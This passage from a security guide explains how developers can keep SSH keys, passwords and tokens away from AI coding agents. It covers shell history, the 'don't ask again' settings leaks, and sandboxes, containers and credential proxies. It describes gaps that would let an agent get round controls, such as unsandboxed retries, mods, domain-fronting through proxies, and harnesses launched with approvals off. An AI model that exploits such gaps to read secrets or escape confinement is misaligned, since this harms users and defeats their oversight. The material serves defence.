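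On an OpenSSH server, an administrator can write restrictions next to each public key in the authorized_keys file. A forced command makes the server run one command, whatever the person logging in asks for. A source address limit makes the server accept the key only from certain network addresses. The "restrict" option turns off forwarding and interactive terminals. Certificates can carry similar limits, but OpenBSD notes that certificates permit forwarding and terminals by default.

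These restrictions suit the deployment key that Jonas had to leave without a passphrase. Suppose his colleague agrees to run the nightly job from the company's build server, with a new key that exists only there. The production web server accepts this key only from the build server's address and only to run the deployment script. An attacker who copies the key can't use it from another address or get a command line on the production server.

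An agent running on the build server can still use the key, because its connection comes from the right address. It can run only the deployment script, but that script installs whatever is in the repository. If the agent can also change the repository, it can get its own code onto the production server. A source address limit that covers the whole VPN would be weaker, because the key would then work from every employee's laptop.

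Code hosts offer a similar restriction. An SSH key registered to Jonas's personal GitHub account gives access to every repository he can access. A deploy key belongs to one repository and is read-only unless an administrator allows it to write. Someone who steals a read-only key can download the source code and its history, including any passwords in old commits, but can't change anything. An agent or build job that only needs to fetch code should have a read-only deploy key.

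### Host names in known_hosts and the SSH config file

Even when the key is protected, an agent can still read server names in the known_hosts file. ssh-keygen can hash the names already in that file, but it saves the unhashed original in the same directory with the ending .old. The user has to delete that copy and turn on hashing for new entries.

Hashing the host names prevents the owner from reading the list. ssh-keygen can still search the hashed file for a name and remove it, but only if the user knows the name.

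An attacker can still guess hashed names, and hashing leaves the number of entries and each server's public host key visible. Servers give their host key to anyone who connects, and researchers collect these keys by scanning the internet, so an attacker can identify a public server by its host key without guessing its name. An internal server like build01 wouldn't appear in an internet scan, but someone already inside the company's network could match its key the same way.

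The addresses in the SSH config file have to stay readable because SSH needs them to connect, but users can delete entries for servers they no longer use. Deleting known_hosts would be a mistake because SSH could no longer detect that a server's identity had changed, and destination limits wouldn't work.

Hashing is worth doing because it takes only a minute and may defeat a program that only looks for readable names, but it does not replace a passphrase.

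### Replacing an old key

Users can lock themselves out if they remove an old key before the new one works. Unless there are signs of theft, in which case the old key has to go first, the safe order is:

1. Create the new key pair, with a strong passphrase or in hardware, and add a comment that states its purpose.
2. Add the new public key to every account that accepts the old one, and leave the old one in place.
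3. Log in with the new key from a second terminal, keeping an existing session open in the first.
4. Switch scripts, scheduled jobs and the SSH config file to the new key.
5. Watch the servers' login records for the old key's fingerprint until every regular job has run, including monthly ones.
6. Remove the old public key from every account, and the old private key from ssh-agent.
7. Try to log in with the old key, and delete its file and backups once every server has refused it.

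The test in step 3 can easily mislead. SSH may offer several keys during one login, so a successful connection doesn't prove that the new key was the one that worked. This command ignores the config file and offers only the named key:

```
ssh -F none -o IdentitiesOnly=yes -i ~/.ssh/new_key deploy@build01.corp.example
```

For step 7, the user specifies the old key instead and adds `-o PreferredAuthentications=publickey` so that SSH doesn't fall back on a password. The server should respond with "Permission denied". A timeout or an unknown host name doesn't show whether the old key still works, because the connection failed before the server could check the key.

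Removing a public key doesn't end sessions that are already open, so an administrator should close any that began with the old key. Some companies run a program that rewrites the list of accepted keys every night from a central record. If the old key is still in that record, the program will restore it overnight, and a test on the day of the change won't show this.

An administrator with many servers can also add the old key to a revocation list. Servers that use the list refuse the key even if someone forgot to remove it from an account. ssh-keygen can check whether a key is on the list, but only a login attempt shows whether a server uses the list.

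## Keeping secrets out of shell history, configuration files and agent logs

Jonas's scan found seven copies of his production database password. He has since replaced it, but the new one will spread the same way unless he changes how he types and stores it. A passphrase can still protect an SSH key after an agent has copied the file, but a database password has no such protection, so anyone who reads it and can reach the database can log in.

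### How a secret gets into shell history

The shell saves each command as the user typed it. A secret usually gets in as an argument, in a request header or as a variable set at the start of the line, as in these invented examples:

```
mysql -u app -pwinterberry7
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-TOKEN" https://api.corp.example
PGPASSWORD=winterberry7 psql -h db01.corp.example -U app
```

Putting a secret in an environment variable is slightly safer than passing it as an argument, because on most Linux systems other accounts can see a program's arguments while it runs. Either way, a secret typed in the command ends up in the shell history. People also type passwords at the shell prompt by accident, thinking a program is still waiting for one.

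Some programs keep their own history. If Jonas changes his password by typing an SQL statement in psql, the PostgreSQL command-line program, psql saves the statement, including the password, in `.psql_history`. The `\password` command avoids this by prompting for the new password separately.

### Settings that stop the shell recording a command

Bash and zsh can leave out commands that start with a space or match a pattern. PowerShell can stop saving history to disk altogether.

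```
# bash, in ~/.bashrc
HISTCONTROL=ignorespace
HISTIGNORE='*PASSWORD=*:*Bearer *'

# zsh, in ~/.zshrc
setopt HIST_IGNORE_SPACE
HISTORY_IGNORE='(*PASSWORD=*|*Bearer *)'

# PowerShell, in the profile
Set-PSReadLineOption -HistorySaveStyle SaveNothing
```

The leading space works only if the user remembers to type it, which is easiest to forget when pasting a command from a setup guide. The patterns apply automatically, but they catch only what their author anticipated, and the two above would miss the mysql command in the first example. In zsh, the pattern takes effect when the shell writes the history file, so a matching command stays available in the open window. Bash checks only the first line of a multi-line command.

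Recent versions of PowerShell already leave a line out of the history file if it contains a word that suggests a secret, such as "password" or "token". They would save the mysql command too. Turning off the history file doesn't affect the separate PowerShell logs that some companies collect for security monitoring.

None of these settings cover an agent's commands, because an agent normally runs them in a non-interactive shell, which keeps no history. The harness records them in the agent transcript instead.

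### Entering a secret without putting it in the command

The simplest method is to leave the password out and let the program ask for it, as psql and mysql both do. For a program that accepts only a variable, bash and zsh can read the value without displaying or recording it:

```
read -rs PGPASSWORD
export PGPASSWORD
psql -h db01.corp.example -U app
unset PGPASSWORD
```

Until the last line runs, every program started from that window inherits the password, so Jonas shouldn't start his agent there. In PowerShell 7.1 or later, `Read-Host -MaskInput` does the same job as `read -rs`.

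A command can also fetch the secret from a password manager as it runs, so the shell history contains the name of the entry rather than the secret.

### Cleaning an existing history

Deleting a line from the history file often fails because an open window has its own copy in memory and writes it back on closing. For bash and zsh, this order avoids the problem:

1. Run `unset HISTFILE` in every open window, which stops the window from saving its history. Any commands it hasn't yet saved will be lost.
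2. Close every window except one.
3. Open the history file in a text editor, delete the lines and save. On a Mac, check the .zsh_sessions or .bash_sessions folder as well.
4. Delete any backup that the editor made, close the last window and check the file from a new one.

A user can check the history for a password by searching for the name of the program or variable it was used with. Typing the password into a search command puts it back into the history.

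PowerShell normally writes each command to its history file immediately. `(Get-PSReadLineOption).HistorySavePath` gives the file's location, and the user can edit the file after closing other PowerShell windows. `Clear-History` doesn't change that file.

A secret found in shell history needs replacing, even if it is also deleted from the file. Reading a file normally leaves no record, so Jonas can't tell whether an agent or another program has already read his password. Deleting it from the history also leaves it in backups and in the home directory copied from his old laptop. He should replace the password before cleaning the history.

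### Where to keep a secret instead

Users can compare places to keep a secret by asking whether a program running under their account could read it without their noticing, and what else they would lose if it were stolen.

| Place | Can a program read it silently? | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file, such as .env | Yes | Every other secret in the file |
| Environment variable | Yes | The program's other variables |
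| System keychain, unlocked | Usually on Linux and Windows; on macOS, if the item trusts the program | Often the other entries in the keychain |
| Password manager with approval for each use | No, but the approved program gets the value | Whatever else the approval covers |
| Service that issues short-lived tokens | Yes, until the token expires | Further tokens, if the login to the service is also readable |

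Plain files fail both tests. NordLayer's assistant needed one GitLab token but also got the production passwords stored beside it. Telling the agent to leave the file alone is weak protection, and the blog post *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) calls for stronger ways to deny access to sensitive files. A plain file is still fine for a secret like Jonas's test database password, which gives access only to sample data.

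Environment variables keep a secret off the disk, but Linux also makes each program's variables available as a file that the same user's other programs can read. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) describes this problem in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub's automated workflows. The product could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its file-reading tool could still open the variables file and obtain the workflow's Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in Claude Code 2.1.128.

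A system keychain encrypts secrets on disk, which helps if someone steals the laptop. It helps less against an agent, because the keychain is normally unlocked while the user is working. On macOS, each keychain item has a list of trusted programs, and the user sees a prompt if any other program tries to read it. But when a developer creates an item with the command-line tool `security`, that tool is normally on the list, so an agent can run it to read the secret without a prompt.

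Requiring approval for each use is the first of these options that gives the user a chance to notice an agent requesting a secret. It has the same weakness as ssh-agent's confirmation prompt, because people approve a request that arrives when they expect one. Some managers also accept every request from the same terminal window for several minutes after an approval, which could include the agent's requests.

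Many secret managers can start a program with the secret already in its environment, so the agent sees the command and its output but not the value. This works well against accidental exposure. But if the agent chooses the program, it can run one that prints its environment. Supplying the credential through a proxy outside the agent's reach prevents this.

An agent can still read a short-lived token, but any copy soon stops working. For example, Amazon's managed databases can accept a token valid for 15 minutes instead of a password. Jonas should use something like this for production if his company's database supports it, and a password manager that requires approval if it doesn't. In either case, an agent working on sample data shouldn't have the production login.

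### Transcripts, memory files and instructions

Agent transcripts can also store secrets unintentionally. A transcript can contain a password that the user pasted into a prompt, that the agent put in a command, or that appeared in the output. It usually contains the host name and user name too, so a thief can easily tell what the password opens.

Claude Code keeps its transcripts in the .claude folder in the user's home directory, and the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting controls how long they stay there. A week is enough for many people, but investigators need transcripts after an incident, so a company may want to copy them to protected storage before deleting the local ones.

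Memory files hold notes that an agent writes for later sessions, and instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, hold a project's standing directions. Radware's *The New .env* points out that agents read instruction files at the start of every session. A database password in an instruction file therefore goes to the model's provider each time, even if the task doesn't involve the database. The file should say where a secret is stored without including its value.

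Mini Shai-Hulud already searches for agents' configuration files, and malware can steal transcripts the same way. Even if the malware's scanner misses a password in the middle of a command, a thief with the whole transcript can search it again later using better tools.

### What "don't ask again" saves

When Claude Code asks permission to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in .claude/settings.local.json, inside the project folder. The rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command, including any password in it. On the ironPeak blog, one user describes glancing at each request for half a second, allowing it, and later finding that the saved commands, secrets included, had gone into a repository.

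Apiiro searched public GitHub for such files between November 1 and 3, 2026, and published its results on November 5. The most detailed breakdown is in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026).

| Where Apiiro looked | Files found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 104,185 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Earlier versions of that file | | 734 further secrets in 509 repositories |
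| Settings files that teams share on purpose | 76,011 | Secrets in 298 files |
| All sources, including transcripts | | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

About 1% of the current local settings files held a secret. Reports of the study give both 1,105 and 1,994 as the number of affected repositories. The smaller number appears to count repositories with a secret in the current local file, and the larger one appears to add those with a secret in an old version, a shared settings file, a transcript or a similar file.

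The 1,379 secrets in current files included 379 database passwords, 43 SSH logins for public servers, 23 AWS keys and six private keys. Some of the SSH logins were for root, the account with full control of a server. Half of the files had been public for more than 217 days. People had also made copies of the repositories, and 211 of these forks still held the same secrets.

Apiiro, which sells security products, counted a value as a real secret if the value matched a provider's key format or appeared with the address of a public host. It did not try any of the credentials, so some of the 2,539 may have expired. One organisation that Apiiro contacted confirmed that its key still worked.

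GitGuardian checked everything uploaded between January 2025 and November 7, 2026, including files that were no longer public, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). It found 31,088 distinct credentials, of which 5,343, or about one in six, worked when detected. The monthly number had peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fallen to 959 by October, before Apiiro published anything. GitGuardian said it didn't know why.

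### Why the protections failed

When Claude Code first creates the file in a repository, it tries to keep the file out of git by adding the name to the user's personal git ignore list. That list stays on one computer, so it doesn't protect a clone on another machine. It also doesn't protect a folder that becomes a repository later, or a file that git already tracks.

Gitleaks flagged 564 (50%) of Apiiro's 1,122 files containing leaks, TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), and both missed 215. These figures imply that both tools flagged only 300 of the same files, so running them together catches far more (81%) than running either alone. The leaks that both missed were mostly passwords typed into commands.

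The file can also leak through published software. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits Kirill Efimov with first noticing it in packages published on npm. Lakera then scanned about 46,500 packages, and TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 contained the file. Of those files, 33 contained credentials. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where people share packaged software, and one Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of the same image.

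### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News on November 7. He said that Claude Code had not previously removed secrets and that the team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks, including basic secret scanning. He recommended Auto mode instead of saved rules. When a reader pointed out that Auto mode could expose secrets in the same way, he answered, "Yeah good catch." By November 8, Anthropic had given no date for a fix, although users had been raising the problem since August 2025, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*.

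The evidence is against Cherny's further claim that people must have created the exposed files by hand because Claude Code excludes the ones it creates. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found that every secret was in a rule with exactly the form the permission prompt writes. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories, Claude was listed as a co-author of a commit that changed the file. The gaps in the personal ignore list are enough to explain how the files were exposed without anyone writing them by hand or forcing them into the repository.

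The problem may affect more than one product. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents, and Claude Code was the only one it could confirm saves complete approved commands in the project folder by default. But Cybernews reports that Apiiro also found secrets in GitHub Copilot's automatic approval settings and in agents' memory files and deployment notes.

### Keeping approvals out of a repository

Apiiro advises developers to approve command patterns instead of exact commands, which keeps any password in the command out of the approval rule. But a pattern that allows any psql command also lets the agent delete a table without asking. Removing the secret from the command and then approving the exact command is safer.

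The project's own .gitignore should also list the settings file, since every clone of the repository includes that entry. If git already tracks the file, `git rm --cached` stops tracking it and leaves it on disk.

GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes a server rule that rejects any push that adds a file with that name. The rule ignores changes to files git already tracks, so a team has to remove existing copies first. A rule set for a group of projects applies only to projects created afterwards, so administrators have to add it to older ones separately. GitLab can also scan the contents of each push for secrets, which should catch tokens more reliably than ordinary passwords.

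Teams should be careful with secrets even in private repositories. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain a leak. Since making Anthropic a secret scanning partner, GitHub (2024) has forwarded Anthropic tokens exposed in public repositories to the company, which revokes them. A password like the one to Jonas's database isn't revoked automatically in this way.

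### Following one password

Suppose Jonas goes back to his old habits with the new production password. He types a psql command that starts by setting the password as a variable, then pastes the same line into his agent and asks why a query is slow. The agent asks to run the command, and he chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". The project folder isn't a git repository yet, so nothing adds the settings file to his ignore list. Later he turns the folder into a repository and asks the agent to commit and push everything.

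| Step | New copy of the password | What would have stopped this copy |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas types the command | Shell history | Letting psql ask for the password, or a leading space with the right setting |
| He pastes it into the agent | Transcript and the model provider | Giving the agent a command that fetches the password from a manager |
| He saves the approval | Settings file in the project | Approving the command once, or taking the password out of it |
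| The agent commits and pushes | Git history, the code host and later clones | A .gitignore entry in the project, or the server's filename rule |

The leading space would have kept the password out of the shell history only, and the .gitignore entry would have kept it out of the commit only. Fetching it from a password manager would have kept it out of the history, the pasted line, the approval and the commit, as long as no command printed it. A 15-minute token typed the same way would have reached the same places, but it would have expired long before the evening push.

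Once the push has gone through, Jonas should replace the password before deleting anything. He can then remove the rule and the transcript and clean the shell history. Rewriting the git history can wait, because the old password will no longer work and a rewrite disrupts everyone who has cloned the repository.

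## Restricting what an agent can read and where it can send data

However carefully Jonas cleans up his laptop, some secrets have to stay on it because he uses them himself. He can still keep his agent away from them. This table puts the available controls in rough order of strength, weakest first, although a carelessly configured virtual machine can protect less than a good sandbox. (The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs have to ask for files and connections.)

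| Control | What enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Only the model | The model may ignore it, and an attacker can override it |
| Approval prompt | The harness, and whoever answers | People approve without reading |
| Deny rule | Usually the harness | A rule for the file-reading tool may not cover shell commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel | It may limit writing but not reading |
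| Container | The kernel | The agent can read every folder mounted in it |
| Separate user account | The kernel | Some files are readable by every account |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the program that runs it | Shared folders and copied credentials |

### Approval prompts

An approval prompt makes the harness hold a command until the user answers. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, calls fatigue a major concern, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Even careful readers see only the command, so a request to run the project's tests doesn't show them which files the test script opens. Prompts can still help. AIShellJack's high success rates came from tests that approved every command automatically.

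In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined what approvals change in Codex, Gemini CLI and the open-source coding agent OpenCode. They listed 599 actions, such as reading a credentials file or deleting a file outside the project. For each of the products' settings, they worked out whether the agent could take each action at all, and whether it could do so without anyone else's agreement.

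| Setting | Actions possible | Actions the agent can take alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |

Turning approvals off in Codex made only two more actions possible. Mainly, it removed the need for the user or, in the automatic mode, a reviewing model to approve 279 actions. Approvals therefore protect a key only if the user or model refuses the request. Gemini CLI's Plan mode instead removes the shell, which leaves only 76 possible actions. The study shows what each setting permits, not how often a reviewer would refuse.

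Approvals also depend on how the harness was started. The s1ngularity malware simply launched its victims' agents with approvals off.

### Deny rules

A deny rule makes the harness refuse a path or command without asking for approval. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks the Read tool from .ssh applies to the harness's own file tools. It doesn't by itself stop a Python script launched by a shell command, because the script opens files through the operating system. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that permission rules work inside the Claude Code process, while the sandbox covers shell commands and everything they start.

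Listing `.ssh` under the `denyRead` setting in Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from reading the folder, but Anthropic notes that the Read tool still can. A `Read` deny rule for the folder is better because Claude Code also includes those rules in the sandbox's configuration, so when the sandbox is on, the rule blocks both the Read tool and shell commands.

OpenCode's Plan mode has a similar gap. It restricts the file-editing tool but leaves the shell available, and Chen and colleagues found that it permitted the same 537 actions as the ordinary Build mode.

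Codex has a beta feature called permission profiles, in which the operating system enforces deny rules on the commands Codex runs. OpenAI's *Permissions* suggests exact paths for fixed locations such as .ssh and patterns for files such as .env. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile. On Linux and Windows, Codex may search for files that match a pattern before the sandbox starts, down to a set depth, so a matching file in a deeper folder may stay readable. A pattern for names ending in .env also misses .env.production.

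### Operating-system sandboxes

In a sandbox, the kernel checks each attempt to open a file or network connection. Programs started by a sandboxed command inherit its limits. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux for sandboxing.

By default, the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex don't hide a developer's SSH keys, though a developer who turns one on could reasonably expect it to. Claude Code's sandbox limits where commands can write but lets them read almost the whole disk, including .ssh. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* describes the same arrangement in Codex.

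Claude Code's sandbox is also off until the user enables it. It covers only shell commands, so hooks, local MCP servers and the harness run with the user's full access.

If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user or a reviewing model normally has to approve the retry, but a saved "don't ask again" rule that matches the command approves it automatically. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless `failIfUnavailable` is enabled.

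Claude Code also supports mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside the program. Any process a mod starts runs outside the command sandbox. According to Anthropic's changelog, since November 9, 2026, mods that Claude writes turn on without asking in Auto mode, even if a company has prohibited unsandboxed commands. A company that relies on the command sandbox should check its policy on mods or run all of Claude Code in an isolated environment.

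Ordinary project needs also weaken sandboxes. *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration*, published by the software company makandra in July 2026, recommends making the home directory unreadable and turning off retries. But the same settings run all git commands outside the sandbox and allow access to every Unix socket, a type of local connection that databases often use. ssh-agent and Docker also listen on Unix sockets, and Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the whole machine.

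### Containers, virtual machines and separate accounts

Running the harness inside the boundary closes most of these gaps, because its file tools, hooks and MCP servers then have the same limits as shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several ways to do this, including a standalone version of the sandbox, containers and virtual machines. Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient for unattended work and recommends these options instead.

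A container gives programs their own filesystem, plus any folders the user mounts from the host machine. If the user mounts their home directory so that their tools can find their settings, the AI agent can still read .ssh. Mounting ssh-agent's socket lets the AI agent use the user's unlocked keys, and some editors forward that socket into development containers automatically.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it offers better protection if an attacker exploits a kernel flaw. For protecting keys from an ordinary agent, the choice of shared folders matters more. Docker, for example, promotes small virtual machines in which the agent can read only the project folder, and argues that the file search in s1ngularity would have found nothing there. That is true only if the developer installs the malicious package inside the virtual machine, because installing it in an ordinary terminal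 runs the malware on the laptop itself. In either case, the agent can read a .env file in the project folder.

Running the agent under a separate user account is simpler, because the permissions on Jonas's private keys then stop it from reading them. The account must not have administrator rights, and Jonas should check for credential files that other accounts can read. Codex's stronger Windows sandbox can use dedicated accounts with fewer rights in this way.

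### What the products allow by default

Defaults change between releases, so the table gives the date of the information and, where available, the version. "Unconfirmed" means users should test the setting before relying on it.

| Product and date | Can it read outside the project? | Do commands have network access? | How to change reading | How to change network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, about 2.1.285, October 21, 2026 | Yes, even with the sandbox on | Yes; with the sandbox on, new hosts need approval | Turn on the sandbox and `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` | Turn on the sandbox and list hosts in `allowedDomains` |
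| Codex, May to July 2026 | Yes | No | Use a permission profile that denies `:root` | Enable it in the profile and list domains |
| Cursor editor on macOS, May 2026 | After approval | Trusted hosts only; others need approval | Agent settings or permissions.json | Agent settings or sandbox.json |
| Gemini CLI, September 2026 | Unconfirmed; Default mode asks before most actions | Unconfirmed | Plan mode removes the shell | Unconfirmed |
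| GitHub Copilot | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Cursor row relies on Plaskett, who says that access outside the project triggers a prompt but doesn't say whether this applies to reading, writing or both. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that Codex's usual mode keeps the network off. Two products from one company can also behave differently. In Anthropic's desktop app, the Cowork tab uses a virtual machine, while the Code tab works directly on local files.

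These settings are a reasonable start for Claude Code. In `~/.claude/settings.json`, they apply to every project:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true,
    "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)", "Read(~/.aws/**)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The deny rules matter if Jonas ever starts the agent in his home directory, because .ssh would then be part of the working directory.

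For Codex, a profile can deny the whole disk and then allow the project and the system folders that common tools need:

```toml
default_permissions = "project-only"

[permissions.project-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.project-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
```

Companies can enforce some of this centrally. OpenAI lets administrators list the profiles that employees may choose, and Codex rejects all others. Anthropic lets administrators require the sandbox, but developers can still use their own settings to exempt commands from it, and no central setting prevents this.

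### Hiding the network interfaces

File rules do not hide network details such as Mara's VPN address and route, because a program gets them from the kernel. Using a separate user account does not hide them either.

On Linux, a network namespace hides the host's network interfaces, addresses and routes from the processes inside it. The kernel gives those processes their own set, and they can list only that set. Claude Code's Linux sandbox runs each command in a namespace with no connection to the user's network. The command normally finds only a loopback interface, which a machine uses to send traffic to itself. Permitted traffic goes through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.

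macOS has no equivalent. Seatbelt blocks connections there, but a sandboxed command can probably still list the interfaces.

The next table shows what a program on Mara's laptop would typically find, and whether it could still connect to build01.

| Where the program runs | What it sees | Can it connect to build01? |
|---|---|---|
| Her account or a separate one | Wi-Fi, the VPN address and its route | Yes |
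| Claude Code's sandbox on macOS | Probably the same | Only through the proxy, if it allows build01 |
| Claude Code's sandbox on Linux | A loopback interface | Only through the proxy, if it allows build01 |
| A container on Docker's default network | A virtual interface, perhaps 172.17.0.2, and a route through the laptop | Usually |
| A virtual machine that shares the laptop's connection | A virtual interface and a route through the laptop | Usually |

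The VPN is not visible from inside the container, but the laptop forwards the container's traffic and will usually send traffic for the company's addresses through the VPN. Mara therefore needs to block those addresses as well as hide them. She should also avoid Docker's host networking option, which exposes the laptop's own network interfaces to the container.

Other information can reveal the same network. Docker normally copies the host's DNS settings into a container, including any internal domain name, such as corp.example. An SSH config file in a mounted folder could contain the names of servers on that network.

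Codex's built-in proxy blocks host names that resolve to private addresses unless the user changes a setting. Claude Code's built-in proxy blocks names that resolve to the machine itself or to a cloud provider's metadata service, but it connects to intranet hosts that the user has allowed. Allowing all of corp.example would therefore also allow build01.

### Limiting where data can go

Restricting outbound connections limits the damage if an agent reads a secret despite the file rules. The usual method is to allow only the addresses that commands need. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

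The main weakness is that an allowed destination may accept data from anyone. For example, an agent that is allowed to reach GitHub could send data to an attacker's account there. By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the host name a program requests but does not inspect the encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that a program might exploit this to reach an unlisted site, for example by naming an allowed host and contacting a different one on the same content delivery network. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check for this, but it needs strong protection because it also decrypts every password that passes through.

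Approvals can also let commands reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. In Claude Code's mode that bypasses permissions, commands can contact unlisted hosts unless the user turns on `strictAllowlist`, which covers only sandboxed commands. The harness's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and the web addresses it requests can contain stolen data.

An agent that uses a hosted model must also be able to contact the model's provider, and data can leave through that provider's service. Darktrace showed this in a laboratory test, which Help Net Security reported in *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*.

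### Proxies that add the credential

An agent often needs a token to call a web service, but it doesn't have to hold the real one. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead. When a command sends a request containing the placeholder, the proxy replaces it with the real token if the request is going to an approved host. Anything the command prints or saves contains only the placeholder.

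Docker's sandboxes work in a similar way, keeping the real credentials in the host's keychain. To check this, Docker suggests printing the OpenAI key variable from inside the sandbox, where its value is "proxy-managed". According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, users of some agents can also sign in on the host, so that the token never enters the sandbox.

The proxy has to decrypt requests to insert the token, and Claude Code's support for this is experimental. The proxy also has to sign AWS requests again with the real key, because they include a signature calculated over their contents. SSH logins and most database connections don't use web requests, so this kind of proxy can't help with them.

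Two of Claude Code's defaults can expose secrets. If the user doesn't say which hosts may receive the real token, the proxy inserts it in requests to every allowed host, and the agent could read it if one of those hosts repeats the request in its reply. If the user asks Claude Code to mask part of a file but the pattern matches nothing, commands can read the real file unless the user chooses a stricter option.

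An agent can still use a token it cannot read, much as it can use a key in ssh-agent, so it can delete repositories if the token allows that. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how Claude Code's web version limits what the agent can do with a token. The sandbox holds a limited git credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks that a push is going to the right branch before adding the real token.

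### A setup for pushing code and using a test database

Suppose Jonas wants an agent to work on an online shop. The agent needs to install npm packages, query a test database and push its changes to GitHub. In Claude Code's command sandbox, most database programs fail to connect because they don't use its proxy, and on macOS, git over SSH fails too. The documented workaround is to run such commands outside the sandbox, which gives them Jonas's full access.

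He therefore uses containers. First he makes a separate clone of the repository in `~/agent/shop`. A fresh clone leaves out ignored files such as .env, although he still has to scan it for secrets in old commits. He saves this configuration somewhere else, because an agent that could edit it could mount his home directory the next time the containers start:

```yaml
services:
  agent:
    image: corp/agent-tools:1
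    user: "1000:1000"
    working_dir: /work
    volumes:
      - ~/agent/shop:/work
      - agent-home:/home/dev
    environment:
      HTTPS_PROXY: http://proxy:3128
      DATABASE_URL: postgres://app:sample@testdb:5432/app
    networks: [closed]
    depends_on: [proxy, testdb]
  testdb:
    image: postgres:17
    environment:
      POSTGRES_USER: app
      POSTGRES_PASSWORD: sample
    networks: [closed]
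  proxy:
    image: ubuntu/squid
    volumes:
      - ./squid.conf:/etc/squid/squid.conf:ro
    networks: [closed, open]
networks:
  closed:
    internal: true
  open:
volumes:
  agent-home:
```

(The first image is invented and contains the agent and the build tools.) The agent's container has the project folder and its own home directory, which is otherwise empty. It has no ssh-agent or Docker socket. The "closed" network has no route to the internet or the VPN, so the agent can contact the test database directly but needs the proxy for everything else.

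The proxy accepts encrypted connections to three hosts:

```
acl tunnel method CONNECT
acl https port 443
acl listed dstdomain api.anthropic.com github.com registry.npmjs.org
http_access allow tunnel https listed
http_access deny all
http_port 3128
```

Anthropic says Claude Code needs access to two more hosts if the user signs in with an account. Jonas avoids this by using a separate API key with a low spending cap.

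The agent pushes code with a GitHub token that works only for this repository and expires after 30 days. The token can change the repository's contents but not its automated workflows, and a GitHub rule blocks direct pushes to the main branch. Git stores the token in the container, so the agent can read it. A proxy outside the container that added the token to the agent's requests would be safer, but Jonas decides that a short-lived token for a single repository is an acceptable risk.

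Jonas never runs git or the project's scripts in the agent's clone. The agent can write to that folder, including git's hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. If he made a commit there from his own terminal, a malicious hook would run outside the container with all his permissions. Instead, he reads the agent's changes on GitHub, then fetches them into his own copy.

### Testing it with dummy files

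Before using the setup, Jonas makes four harmless files that contain the same unusual sentence. He puts one in .ssh, one elsewhere in his home directory, one in another project and one in the agent's project folder. If a search can't find the file in the agent's project folder, the test isn't working, and failing to find the other three doesn't show that access to them is blocked.

He then opens a shell inside the agent's container and tries the following:

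| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Open the dummy file in the project | The sentence appears |
| Open the dummy file in .ssh by its full path | File not found |
| Search the container's whole disk for the sentence | Only the project file |
| Print the variable that locates ssh-agent | Empty |
| List network interfaces and routes | Loopback and one private address; no VPN |
| Query the test database | Sample data |
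| Open an unlisted website | The proxy refuses |
| Open the same website without the proxy | No connection |
| Connect to build01 | No connection |
| Push to a new branch | Success |
| Push to the main branch, or clone another private repository | GitHub refuses |

Next he asks the agent to repeat the file tests, once with its file-reading tool and once with a shell command. He shouldn't rely on the agent's answers alone, because a model may decline to open a file that looks like a key, which would hide the fact that nothing else was stopping it. To test Claude Code's built-in sandbox, though, he would have to ask Claude to run the commands, since commands a user types at its shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

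Jonas should repeat the test after updating Docker or the agent's image. Older Docker releases passed DNS lookups from closed networks to outside servers, and those lookups can carry data. On Linux, he should also check whether the container can reach services on the laptop through the network's gateway address.

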